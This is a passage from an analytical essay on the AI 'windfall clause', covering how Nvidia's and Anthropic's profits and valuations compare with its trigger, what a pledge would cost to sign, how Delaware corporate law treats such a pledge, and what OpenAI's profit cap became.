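Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) uses the International Monetary Fund's October forecasts to put world output in 2026 at just over $128 trillion. Under the 2020 schedule, a firm would therefore start paying when its annual profits passed $128 billion, and would reach the 20% bracket at $1.28 trillion.

Nvidia, whose chips train and run most advanced AI, reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026. Four such quarters would total $310 billion, or 0.24% of world output. The one quarter's income was about 0.06% of a year's world output, the same share that O'Keefe and colleagues gave for Apple's profits in all of 2018.

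The table shows Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft in the first year their profits passed 0.1% of world output, and the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2022, when oil prices were high. The figures for world output in past years come from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026).

| Company and year | Profit before tax | Share of world output | Payment under the 2020 schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, year to September 2021 | $109 billion | 0.11% | $110 million |
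| Saudi Aramco, 2022 | about $300 billion | 0.3% | about $2 billion |
| Alphabet, 2024 | $120 billion | 0.11% | $80 million |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | $123.6 billion | 0.105% | $54 million |
| Nvidia, at its latest quarterly pace | $310 billion | 0.24% | $1.8 billion |

The Nvidia figure is operating income, which leaves out interest and investment gains, so the company's profit before tax may be somewhat higher. Nvidia would owe less than 0.6% of its profits. It returned about fifteen times that sum to shareholders in the latest quarter.

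O'Keefe and colleagues also underestimated what Aramco would have owed under their clause in 2018. They used its profit after Saudi taxes, $111 billion, but the clause counts profit before tax. Aramco earned more than $200 billion before tax, so it would have owed over $1 billion, not $250 million.

Of these companies, an oil company has come closest to 1%, getting about a third of the way there. Nvidia stands out for its growth. Its operating income was 115% higher than in the same quarter a year earlier, and two more doublings would take it almost to $1.28 trillion.

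The threshold, 1% of world output, will keep rising. The IMF expects world output of $158 trillion in 2031, which would put the threshold at $1.58 trillion. Voronoi's *The World Economy in 2040, in One Chart* (2026) forecasts $227 trillion for 2040, which would put it at $2.27 trillion. Nvidia's profits would have to grow by about 39% a year from their present pace to reach the threshold in 2031, or by about 15% a year to reach it in 2040.

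Nvidia's profit margin also makes a windfall easier to imagine than it was in 2020. O'Keefe and colleagues treated a margin of 20% as unusually high. At that margin, a company needs $6.4 trillion of revenue to earn $1.28 trillion. Nvidia's operating margin is about 67%, so it would need only $1.9 trillion, about four times its current revenue.

Nvidia, the AI-related company closest to earning a windfall, mainly sells equipment to the companies that build AI. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their clause for firms that build or use AI systems capable of generating a windfall. If only the developers of AI models signed, their pledges would not cover Nvidia.

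### The 2020 estimate with a nearer date

O'Keefe and colleagues put the cost of signing at $649 million by assuming a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year forever, starting 41 years later. The table uses the same payment and discounting method, and changes only the date and the odds. All sums are in 2010 dollars, as in the original.

| Years until the first payment | Cost at a 1% chance | Cost at a 10% chance |
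|---|---|---|
| 41 | $0.65 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 10 | $17 billion | $170 billion |

Bringing the windfall forward by 31 years multiplies the pledge's cost by 26, because the costing method reduces the cost by a tenth for each year of waiting. Raising the odds of a windfall from 1% to 10% multiplies the cost by ten. Together, these changes make the pledge about 260 times as expensive. At $170 billion, it would cost about 400 times what the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

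The expected cost of a pledge depends more on how far off the windfall is than on how likely it is. If a firm always expects its windfall in 2060 and never revises the odds, the expected cost still rises by 11% a year as the date approaches, doubling about every six and a half years. A board that waits for clearer prospects before signing will usually face a higher price, even if the prospects never become clearer.

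Neither ten years nor 10% is a forecast. The calculation also keeps the payment at $488 billion, although the firm would owe more in a smaller world economy because $5 trillion of profits would be a larger share of it. If the windfall lasted ten years instead of forever, the cost at a 10% discount rate would be about two-fifths lower.

### Whether 10% is the right discount rate

The 10% rate reflects the risk that investors saw in internet software companies in 2019. The next table shows how much the choice of rate matters for a pledge with a 1% chance of falling due. It uses the usual discounting method, so the 10% row differs a little from the figures above.

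| Discount rate | Cost if payments start in 41 years | Cost if payments start in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $13.9 billion | $62.9 billion |
| 10% | $1.1 billion | $20.7 billion |
| 15% | $0.1 billion | $9.3 billion |

When the windfall was 41 years away, two people's estimates of a pledge's present cost could differ by a factor of more than 100 just because one used a discount rate of 5% and the other 15%. With ten years to go, the estimates differ by a factor of seven. As the date gets closer, the discount rate matters less and the disagreement depends more on the odds of a windfall.

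Shareholders should discount a windfall pledge at the same rate they use for the windfall profits themselves, because the company owes the money only if it has done spectacularly well, and the money comes out of those profits. The case for a lower rate rests on how investors usually treat a debt that a company is certain to owe, which they discount at close to the interest rate on safe bonds.

Whatever discount rate it uses, a board can't consistently tell its investors that the prospect of a windfall is enormously valuable and that a tenth of it is nearly worthless.

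The cost in dollars may still overstate how much a pledge matters to the people who make it, because a dollar matters less to someone who is far richer. Suppose a founder has a $10 billion stake in the company and no other wealth, and a windfall would multiply the stake's value by thirty. With a 1% chance of a windfall and a 9.8% pledge, the founder's expected loss is $294 million, ignoring the years of waiting. Economists often assume that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally however rich someone is. On that assumption, the pledge is as bad for the founder as losing about $10 million now.

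If a pension fund had 1% of its assets in the same company, its total wealth would rise by only 29%. A dollar given up in the windfall would still be worth about 78% as much to the fund as a dollar is today. Some shareholders might even value money more after the windfall than they do today, for example if they bought AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs to AI. The pledge is therefore cheapest for founders, who often have the most say over whether the company signs, and more expensive for ordinary investors.

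### What investors are paying for

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). In the third quarter, it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). The company was therefore valued at about 26 times its annual revenue, based on the third-quarter rate.

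Investors were clearly paying for future profits, but not necessarily for a windfall. At a 10% required return, a company that earned $175 billion a year forever would be worth $1.75 trillion. Those annual profits would be about 0.14% of world output, which is less than Nvidia already earns.

The share price puts a rough ceiling on how likely investors think a windfall is. If Anthropic were certain to earn $5 trillion a year forever, in today's dollars, starting ten years from now, those profits would be worth about $21 trillion today at a 10% discount rate, ignoring tax. An 8% chance of them would account for Anthropic's entire $1.75 trillion valuation and leave nothing for its ordinary prospects. Investors who thought the chance was higher should have been willing to pay more. If they required a 15% return, the ceiling would be about 18%.

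Below the ceiling, we cannot infer from the price alone how likely investors think the windfall is. If they saw a 1% chance, the windfall would make up 12% of Anthropic's value, and a 9.8% pledge would cost shareholders about $21 billion, or 1.2% of the company. At a 5% chance, the windfall would make up about 60% of the value, and the same pledge would cost about $104 billion.

The share price has also moved too much for anyone to draw fine distinctions from it. Fortune reported in December that the shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by December 4, which would make the company worth about $2.2 trillion. If that recovery had come entirely from a change in the odds of the $5 trillion windfall, investors would have raised those odds by at least three percentage points in under two weeks.

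A company's statements to its investors are also evidence, because it can be sued for misleading them. American companies must file a registration statement before selling shares to the public. After reading Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) closely, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI. In Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company with that plan would find it awkward to argue that transformative AI is too remote to affect the cost of a pledge.

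Anthropic also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. This is weaker evidence about the odds, because companies list unlikely dangers in such filings so that nobody can later accuse them of hiding one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counted 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's. Mowshowitz, however, thought the company was trying to sound as normal as possible and played the danger down.

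Anthropic's spending commitments are harder to dismiss as talk. Mowshowitz puts its agreed spending on computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly twelve years of its revenue at the third-quarter pace. Its managers are unlikely to have agreed to this unless they expected revenue to grow several times over. Nvidia raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These contracts are good evidence that both companies expect a much bigger market, but they are far from showing that either expects to earn 1% of world output.

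The removal of OpenAI's cap on investors' returns is consistent with this, since removing a cap on very high returns matters only to investors who think such returns are possible.

Anthropic's accounts also show a practical problem with using profits as the trigger. The company reported a loss of about $80 billion that, as Mowshowitz explains, came from the rising value of its own shares. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, so when the shares rose in value, it had to record a larger debt. A clause based on reported profit before tax would count this as a real loss, so growing optimism about a windfall could reduce what a signatory owed.

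O'Keefe's preferred trigger, the total value of a company's shares, avoids this but would need a much higher threshold. Anthropic's shares were already worth about 1.4% of annual world output on the first day of trading, though the company had just reported a quarterly operating loss.

### Reasons to keep the odds low

Large revenues from AI may not become large profits for any one company. Fortune reported that Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, and that the company blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. When developers compete for scarce computing power, much of what their customers pay goes to chip makers and data centres.

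Nvidia's margins may be under pressure too. It expects to keep 71–72% of its revenue after the direct costs of its products in the next quarter, down from 74.8%. Its forecasts for revenue and operating expenses then imply operating income of about $82 billion, 6% more than in the latest quarter. But the next quarter includes an extra week, so operating income per week would fall slightly. Profits could be higher than this, because companies often forecast cautiously and Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China. Even so, the forecast does not put Nvidia on course to quadruple its weekly profits.

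Investors became more doubtful during the autumn. The main index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Associated Press' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that in October the IMF listed the financial frenzy around AI among the growing risks to the world economy. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed November's worst day to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres. Most of these doubts are about whether AI companies will earn ordinary profits on their spending. They matter to a windfall mainly because a company that runs out of money first will never earn one.

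Many forecasters also expect the most capable AI to arrive well after 2036. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed it would happen this century, the median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

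People inside the industry expect faster progress than the public does. Anthropic found in *The AI expectations gap* (2026) that 91% of the staff who answered its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Employees see unreleased models and know more about AI than the public, but they chose to work at an AI company and often own shares in it.

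The optimists have recently been more accurate, at least on revenue. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by his count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

None of these forecasters estimated the probability that a particular company would earn 1% of world output. A company might earn that much with AI that falls short of the experts' milestone, as Nvidia's profits already suggest, or AI might pass the milestone while competition keeps every developer's profits modest. A forecast of when AI will match professionals is therefore a poor substitute for the probability a board needs.

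If a board still used the experts' date of 2050, with the 1% chance and the 10% rate, signing in 2026 would cost about $5.5 billion. That is five times what the same method gives for 2019, but only about 0.3% of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading. If the board instead expected the windfall in 2036 and put the chance at 5%, the cost would be about $104 billion, or 6% of that value. The board could still call the pledge cheap at $5.5 billion, but shareholders would certainly notice a cost of $104 billion.

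## Whether company law lets directors sign and pay

A board that signs a pledge promises money that would otherwise belong to shareholders, who can sue if they think the directors had no right to promise it. Whether directors have that right depends mostly on the law of Delaware, where more large American companies are incorporated than in any other state. O'Keefe and colleagues concluded that directors may sign. Their argument is strong for a company that doesn't expect a windfall, but it weakens as a windfall approaches.

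### What directors owe shareholders, and what they may give away

Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) describes two core duties. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own.

How closely a judge examines a decision depends largely on who stood to gain from it. The usual standard is the business judgment rule, under which the court defers to directors who were informed, disinterested and acting in good faith. The strictest standard is "entire fairness", which courts typically apply when a controlling shareholder makes a deal with the company. The directors must then prove that both the process and the price were fair.

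Delaware gives every corporation the power to donate to charity, but directors must use that power for the company's benefit. This test is easy to meet, because the benefit can be as vague as goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate gift. Courts even let managers give to their favourite charities. A manager would probably lose the protection of the business judgment rule if the charity employed them, but not if they merely sat on its board. Company law would therefore do little to stop chief executives from steering a windfall towards their own causes, as Larks worries they would.

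The legal scholar Einer Elhauge explains in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (2005) that the gift needs some connection to the company's business. A fund for people who lose their jobs to AI has an obvious connection to an AI company's business. If the company pledged to buy malaria nets instead, it would have to justify the gift more by the goodwill it earned.

The gift must also be reasonable in size. Delaware judges take guidance from federal tax law, which lets a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, shareholders of Occidental Petroleum challenged the company's funding of a museum for the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer. One side put the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, did not decide which figure was right but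 approved a settlement that included the gift. The state's Supreme Court upheld the decision.

O'Keefe and colleagues' payment schedule fits this guide fairly well. Their example firm, with $5 trillion of profits in 2060, would give away $488 billion, or 9.8% of its profits. If taxable income is about the same as profit before tax, the payment passes 10% only when profits reach about 1.9% of world output. A firm with profits equal to a tenth of world output would give about 18%, just above the highest estimate in *Sullivan*. A pledge of half of all profits would be far outside the range. But no judge has had to decide whether a gift of $488 billion is reasonable, and a judge might notice the amount before the percentage.

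### Judging the pledge on the day of signing

O'Keefe and colleagues argue, without relying on those percentages, that a court should judge the pledge by its expected cost when the board signed, not by what the company owes once a windfall arrives. The business judgment rule exists partly to protect directors from hindsight. If judges punished directors for reasonable risks that turned out badly, directors would avoid risks and shareholders would earn less. If the expected cost is the $649 million estimated in 2020, directors could reasonably believe that easier hiring and goodwill would cover it.

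The same reasoning protects directors less as a windfall becomes more likely. Easier hiring might plausibly justify the $5.5 billion that a pledge would cost a company like Anthropic at a 1% chance of a windfall in 2050. At a 5% chance in 2036, the pledge would cost $104 billion, and directors would need to point to benefits worth about 6% of the company's value. O'Keefe and colleagues concede this in an appendix, writing that signing would not breach directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent".

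Directors' legal defence for signing a pledge is therefore strongest when a windfall seems unlikely and weakest when they expect one, which is also when the pledge would be worth most to the public.

Under the business judgment rule, directors need to show only that they made a decision carefully, honestly and for a rational business reason, not that it was worth its cost. A board might argue that the pledge would make a special tax on AI profits less likely, which could save shareholders more than $104 billion. But the directors would need to have considered this, along with the odds of a windfall. If they avoid looking at the company's own forecasts, they neglect their duty to inform themselves, but looking at them creates evidence that shareholders can use in court.

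### The comparison with stock options

O'Keefe and colleagues compare the pledge to paying executives in stock options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price), a practice they call "incontrovertibly permissible". In 2005, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year. When he exercised the options in 2012 and 2013, he gained more than $5.3 billion before tax. O'Keefe and colleagues think the grant was probably appropriate when the board approved it, even though in hindsight it looks absurdly generous for the head of a small start-up.

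Tesla's 2018 award to Elon Musk is a better test, because shareholders challenged it in a case that reached Delaware's highest court. Like a windfall pledge, the award was a board's promise of an enormous sum that the company would owe only if it was extremely successful. It is only an analogy, since the award paid an executive for his work and a windfall pledge gives money to the public.

Musk could earn twelve blocks of options, each for 1% of Tesla's shares. The first required Tesla's market value to reach $100 billion, about twice its value at the time, and each further block required another $50 billion, up to $650 billion. Tesla also had to meet a revenue or profit target for each block.

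Musk's award was estimated to be worth $2.6 billion when the board approved it, according to Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick's opinion in *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024). The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Opinion Awarding Attorney's Fees and Denying Motion to Revise the Post-Trial Opinion* (2024) shows that on 30 January 2024 he held 303,960,630 options to buy shares at $23.33, when the shares were trading at $191.59. At those prices, the options were worth about $51 billion more than it would have cost to exercise them. By December 2025 the award was worth more than $100 billion, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's memo *Delaware Supreme Court* (2025).

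| Measure of the award | Value |
|---|---|
| Estimate when the board approved it, January 2018 | $2.6 billion |
| Cost recorded in Tesla's accounts | $2.3 billion |
| Maximum value disclosed to shareholders in 2018 | $55.8 billion |
| Gain if exercised on 30 January 2024 | $51.1 billion |
| Value in December 2025 | over $100 billion |

The $2.6 billion figure came from a consultant's simulations of Tesla's market value. Tesla reached the first target in 45.55% of them, and the sixth and each later target in less than 10%. The simulations did not include the revenue and profit targets or Tesla's own forecasts.

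Those forecasts were much more optimistic. The version the board reviewed in December 2017 showed Tesla meeting eleven of the sixteen revenue and profit targets by 2020. A more cautious version followed in March 2018, and based on it Tesla reported that three targets were more than 70% likely to be met within about a year. Tesla published this only after shareholders had voted on the award, and the document they used for the vote described the targets as "very difficult to achieve".

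Tesla's directors replied that the forecasts were meant to motivate staff and that the company often missed them. Tesla did miss the March forecasts over the next two years, but Musk had earned all twelve blocks by January 2023, five years after the board approved the award.

The board had also looked for ways to lower the estimate, and the chair of its compensation committee asked for "creative options" to increase the discount on the published value. Requiring Musk to hold the shares for five years cut one draft estimate by about a tenth. An AI company could similarly make a pledge look cheaper by assuming a later windfall or a higher discount rate.

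### What the Delaware courts decided

McCormick cancelled the award in January 2024. Musk owned only 21.9% of Tesla, but she found that he had dominated the negotiations, so she applied the entire fairness test. The directors couldn't show that the award was fair. The board had never asked whether it needed to offer the award, even though Musk already stood to gain more than $10 billion from every $50 billion increase in Tesla's value and had no intention of leaving.

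Her reasoning supports only part of O'Keefe and colleagues' argument. She judged the directors mainly on what they knew in 2018 and did not hold Tesla's later success against them. But she considered the $55.8 billion maximum as well as the $2.6 billion estimate, so a low expected cost did not settle the matter. She later used the grant-date accounting cost of $2.3 billion to set the fee for the shareholder's lawyers. They wanted Tesla shares worth $5.6 billion, and she awarded $345 million, 15% of that accounting cost.

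In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's award in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* and gave the shareholder who had sued $1 in damages. The justices had "varying views" on whether the directors had breached their duties, and left that question undecided. They ruled that cancelling the award was the wrong remedy because Musk had worked six years for it and those years couldn't be returned to him. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a court should judge a remote promise by its expected cost.

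A windfall pledge should be easier to defend than Musk's award in one respect: if the money goes to an independent body, no director or controlling shareholder is on both sides of the deal, so the business judgment rule should apply. It might not apply if a founder controlled both the company and the charity. Since March 2025, Delaware law has generally not treated someone with less than a third of the votes as a controlling shareholder, a threshold that would have excluded Musk. Founders whose special shares carry most of the votes would still be controlling shareholders.

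In another respect, the pledge is easier to challenge than Musk's options. He kept them because he had earned them, while a charity that has waited twenty years for a payment has done much less. The charity could reply that the company had enjoyed twenty years of goodwill and couldn't give that back either. The Supreme Court cited a rule that someone who wants to cancel a deal can't first take "all possible benefits" from it. The charity's case would be stronger if it had done something substantial in return for the promise, such as building a system to distribute the money.

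The Tesla case also shows that a lawsuit over a pledge would expose an AI company's internal forecasts. If the company had told its shareholders that the odds of a windfall were 1%, the shareholders' lawyers would ask for those forecasts.

### Lawful to sign but perhaps not to pay

Suppose a board properly signs a pledge in 2026 and the company owes $488 billion under it in 2046. If the directors in 2046 treat the payment as a new gift, they are giving that money away for almost no benefit to shareholders. Paying may then look like a breach of their duties, even though the promise was lawful.

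O'Keefe and colleagues noticed this "peculiar result" and saw two ways to resolve it. Either directors may never promise anything that could later conflict with their duties, however unlikely the conflict, or a payment is lawful if the company owes it under a contract that was reasonable when the board signed it. They prefer the second because companies constantly make promises of this kind. An insurer's directors, for example, don't breach their duties to shareholders by paying claims after a hurricane, even though the payments bring in no new business.

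On this reading, directors may also honour the contract even when breaking it and paying damages would be cheaper, but shareholders can replace them with directors who would break it.

If a court thought that paying would breach the directors' duties, shareholders could ask it to block the payment. They would have to show that they were right about the law, that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that blocking the payment would be fair overall. Delaware courts seem to treat any threatened breach of these duties as irreparable harm, so the outcome would probably depend on fairness, including fairness to the body expecting the money.

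O'Keefe and colleagues think the courts would protect this body as an innocent party to the contract. They cite a case about the energy company El Paso, which had agreed to merge with Kinder Morgan and not to look for other buyers. El Paso's shareholders asked the court to let the company look anyway. The judge thought they would probably win on the law and suffer irreparable harm, but still refused, because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to a deal that allowed this.

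The protection depends on the counterparty being innocent. In the *Revlon* takeover case, the court blocked a friendly bidder's contractual right to buy some of the company's most valuable assets. O'Keefe and colleagues infer that the judge did not see this bidder as innocent, because it had helped Revlon shut out a rival. A charity might have the same difficulty if the signatory's own executives ran it, or if it knew the board was hiding an expected windfall from shareholders.

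Shareholders who waited to sue until a payment came due would probably also be too late. They normally have three years from the signing of a contract to challenge it. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, shareholders sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986, and argued that each payment was a new wrong. The court disagreed, because the company already owed the payments under the contract. By this reasoning, a payment in 2046 would not give shareholders a new chance to challenge a pledge signed in 2026. Courts can allow more time if directors concealed important facts, so a board that wants its pledge to last has good reason to tell shareholders at the start how likely it thinks a payment is.

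The promise must also be binding. American contract law enforces promises to charities more readily than English law does. In many states, a written promise to a charity binds the donor even if the charity gave nothing in return. California and New York also require that somebody acted on the promise, but O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up an organisation to receive the money would be enough.

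### Public benefit corporations

Some countries don't require corporate gifts to benefit the company. China's company law directs businesses to "bear social responsibilities", which O'Keefe and colleagues consider a promising basis for a windfall clause. But the provision is aspirational and unenforceable, and they stress that none of them is an expert on Chinese law.

An American company can gain some of the same freedom by becoming a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Directors of an ordinary company must explain how helping the public also helps shareholders. In 2010, the Court of Chancery cancelled a takeover defence at the classified-advertising company Craigslist, whose directors wanted to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company could not pursue such a purpose at shareholders'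 expense.

The directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. They can therefore defend a pledge by pointing to the good the money would do. This helps most when a windfall looks likely and the expected-cost argument is weak. They must still give shareholders' interests some weight, so a pledge of the entire windfall would be harder to defend.

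But the directors could also weigh the same three interests and decide to pledge nothing. The public can't sue them for this, because Delaware law says that directors owe no duty to the people who would benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is publicly traded, at least $2 million of its shares. At Anthropic's value on its first day of trading, 2% would be about $35 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply, and a wealthy donor could easily buy that much. Most other shareholders have little reason to demand that the company give away more of their money. If someone did sue, a judge would ask only whether the directors had balanced the interests in a defensible way.

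### Writing the pledge into the charter

A company could make its pledge harder to abandon by putting it in the charter, which can normally be amended only if the directors propose a change and holders of a majority of the votes approve it. This is a weak safeguard for a windfall pledge, because the shareholders who vote are the people who would keep the money if the pledge were dropped. Since 2020, they have also been able to end the company's status as a public benefit corporation by a majority vote instead of two-thirds.

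The charter can require a larger majority, such as 90%, to change the pledge. Even then, the company might escape the pledge by merging into another company whose charter has none, unless the charter's wording also covers mergers.

A contract with an outside body is safer, because shareholders can't vote away a right that belongs to someone else. After McCormick's ruling, Tesla asked its shareholders to approve moving its legal home to Texas. It assured the court that the move would not affect its existing obligations.

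A company can also combine the two methods by giving the counterparty its own class of shares, like the "super-junior" shares that O'Keefe came to favour, and writing those shares' claim on the windfall into the charter. Under Delaware law, an amendment that would weaken a class's special rights needs the approval of that class as well as the usual majority. If a trust holds all the shares in the class, the other shareholders can't weaken those rights without its consent. The charter should also require the trust's consent to any merger that would have the same effect.

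## What became of the profit caps and founders' pledges already made

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which the company announced in 2019 and removed in 2025, is the closest thing to a real test of a windfall pledge.

### The cap and its early loosening

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit but soon found that donations wouldn't pay for the computing power it wanted. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit partnership, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped returns for investors and employees. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected lower multiples in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019). If it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, so most of the money would go to the nonprofit.

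In the announcement, OpenAI described itself as "legally and personally" committed to its mission, but added that it might update the structure as the world changed. The main safeguard was a pair of internal rules for the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of members could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only members without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

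Later investors negotiated their own profit caps, which Fortune (2019) reported would differ from those in the first round. It also reported that Microsoft was not part of that round. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". A cap that low can bind long before a windfall. For example, an investor who bought in at a $30 billion valuation with a ninefold cap would reach it when OpenAI was worth about $270 billion, or somewhat more if it had since sold more shares. By October 2025 OpenAI was worth about $500 billion.

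The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would also raise the first investors' cap, then 100 times their original investment, by 20% a year from 2025. The cap would reach about 620 times the investment after ten years and about 1,540 times after fifteen. If an investment had just reached the cap in 2025 and then grew by less than 20% a year, the nonprofit would never have received anything from it.

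### Why OpenAI removed the cap

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" (OpenAI, 2025). Altman told employees that the profit cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate artificial general intelligence, but not when many companies were developing it. He also expected OpenAI to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, to make its services widely available.

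The first reason is a strange one for removing a high cap, because extreme profits are less likely if many companies share the market. A 100-fold cap would then rarely bind, and investors would gain little from its removal. The reason makes more sense for the lower caps, which could bind at valuations OpenAI had already reached.

OpenAI's need for capital better explains why it removed the caps. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers told California's attorney general that many investors had turned it down because it couldn't offer them conventional shares. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on OpenAI changing its structure soon. The Information reported that OpenAI thought the changes would satisfy a commitment to investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank. Removing the caps also reopened the possibility of selling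 shares to the public.

The conditions on the new money are fairly good evidence that the cap had become an obstacle to fundraising, although OpenAI's lawyers were defending its plan and the company had already raised billions of dollars under the cap. O'Keefe and colleagues had worried that investors would prefer companies without a pledge. Some investors apparently did turn OpenAI down, and others made removing the cap a condition of their investment.

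### What replaced it

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of its shares, then worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of these shares gain value proportionally, with no cap.

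The foundation also received a warrant that gives it additional shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after fifteen years. The number of shares increases with the price. A tenfold rise in that time requires growth of about 16.6% a year. At 15% a year, the price would end up about eight times higher and the foundation would get no additional shares. Only the price at expiry counts, so the foundation would also get none if the price rose twelvefold by 2035 but fell back to nine times its original level by 2040.

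OpenAI describes the additional equity only as "significant", and Zvi Mowshowitz complained that this left outsiders unable to tell what the warrant was worth. The foundation later gave a partial answer in its tax filing, which valued its shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times account quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The warrant therefore made up about 16% of the foundation's assets, even though it will pay nothing unless the share price rises more than tenfold.

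The foundation's current stake is harder to establish. By mid-2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*. *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous and unconfirmed list of OpenAI's owners, puts the foundation's stake at 25.8%, worth $220 billion. The same page says OpenAI raised $122 billion at the $852 billion valuation. If the new shares had diluted the foundation as much as any other owner, its stake would have fallen to about 22%, worth about $190 billion.

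### The cap and the shares compared

Under the cap, the first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch explained in 2019. Suppose that with ordinary shares the same investor owns 0.2% of the company after later share sales, and that the capped claims of all investors and employees total $1 trillion. The $1 trillion is only illustrative, because the real total depends on private agreements.

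| Value to share out | Investor under the cap | Investor with ordinary shares | Nonprofit under the cap | Nonprofit with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $1 billion | $20 billion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The table leaves out the warrant and a capped stake that the nonprofit received in 2019 in exchange for its assets. That stake would have given the nonprofit something even in the first row. With these numbers, the nonprofit would get more under the cap than from ordinary shares only if there were more than about $1.35 trillion to share out. If the capped claims added up to $3 trillion instead, the threshold would be about $4 trillion.

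The warrant could narrow the gap at the highest valuations but is very unlikely to close it. To receive $9 trillion of the $10 trillion, the foundation would need to own 90% of the company, which would leave the other shareholders with no more than they would have received under the cap.

### What the nonprofit gave up

Mowshowitz called the restructuring potentially the largest theft in human history. He thought that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and was left with 26%, and that it had lost much of its power over the company.

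Whether Mowshowitz is right about the money depends largely on how likely extreme profits were. Suppose the $500 billion valuation was an average of two outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. In the first, OpenAI ends up worth $10 trillion in today's money, and in the second, less than $1 trillion. Under the cap, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion in the first case and nothing in the second. If the chance of the first case was 1.4%, the nonprofit's old claim was worth about $130 billion, the same as its new shares. At 3%, the old claim was worth $270 billion, and the nonprofit gave up more than half of it. The chance would have to be above about 2.8% for the nonprofit to have held more than half of a $500 billion company, as Mowshowitz believes it did.

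The exchange therefore benefited the nonprofit if a windfall is very unlikely, and otherwise left it worse off.

Another measure of what the nonprofit's old claim was worth is the $97.4 billion that Elon Musk offered for the nonprofit in February 2025. By October, the foundation's shares were worth about a third more than that. The bid is poor evidence, though, because Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, now runs a rival AI business. OpenAI dismissed the offer as a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising.

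The exchange also gave the nonprofit money sooner. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), which announced the deal, OpenAI's board chair Bret Taylor emphasised that the nonprofit now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". The nonprofit had only about $14 million at the start of 2025. Taylor announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against risks from AI, but set no deadline for spending it.

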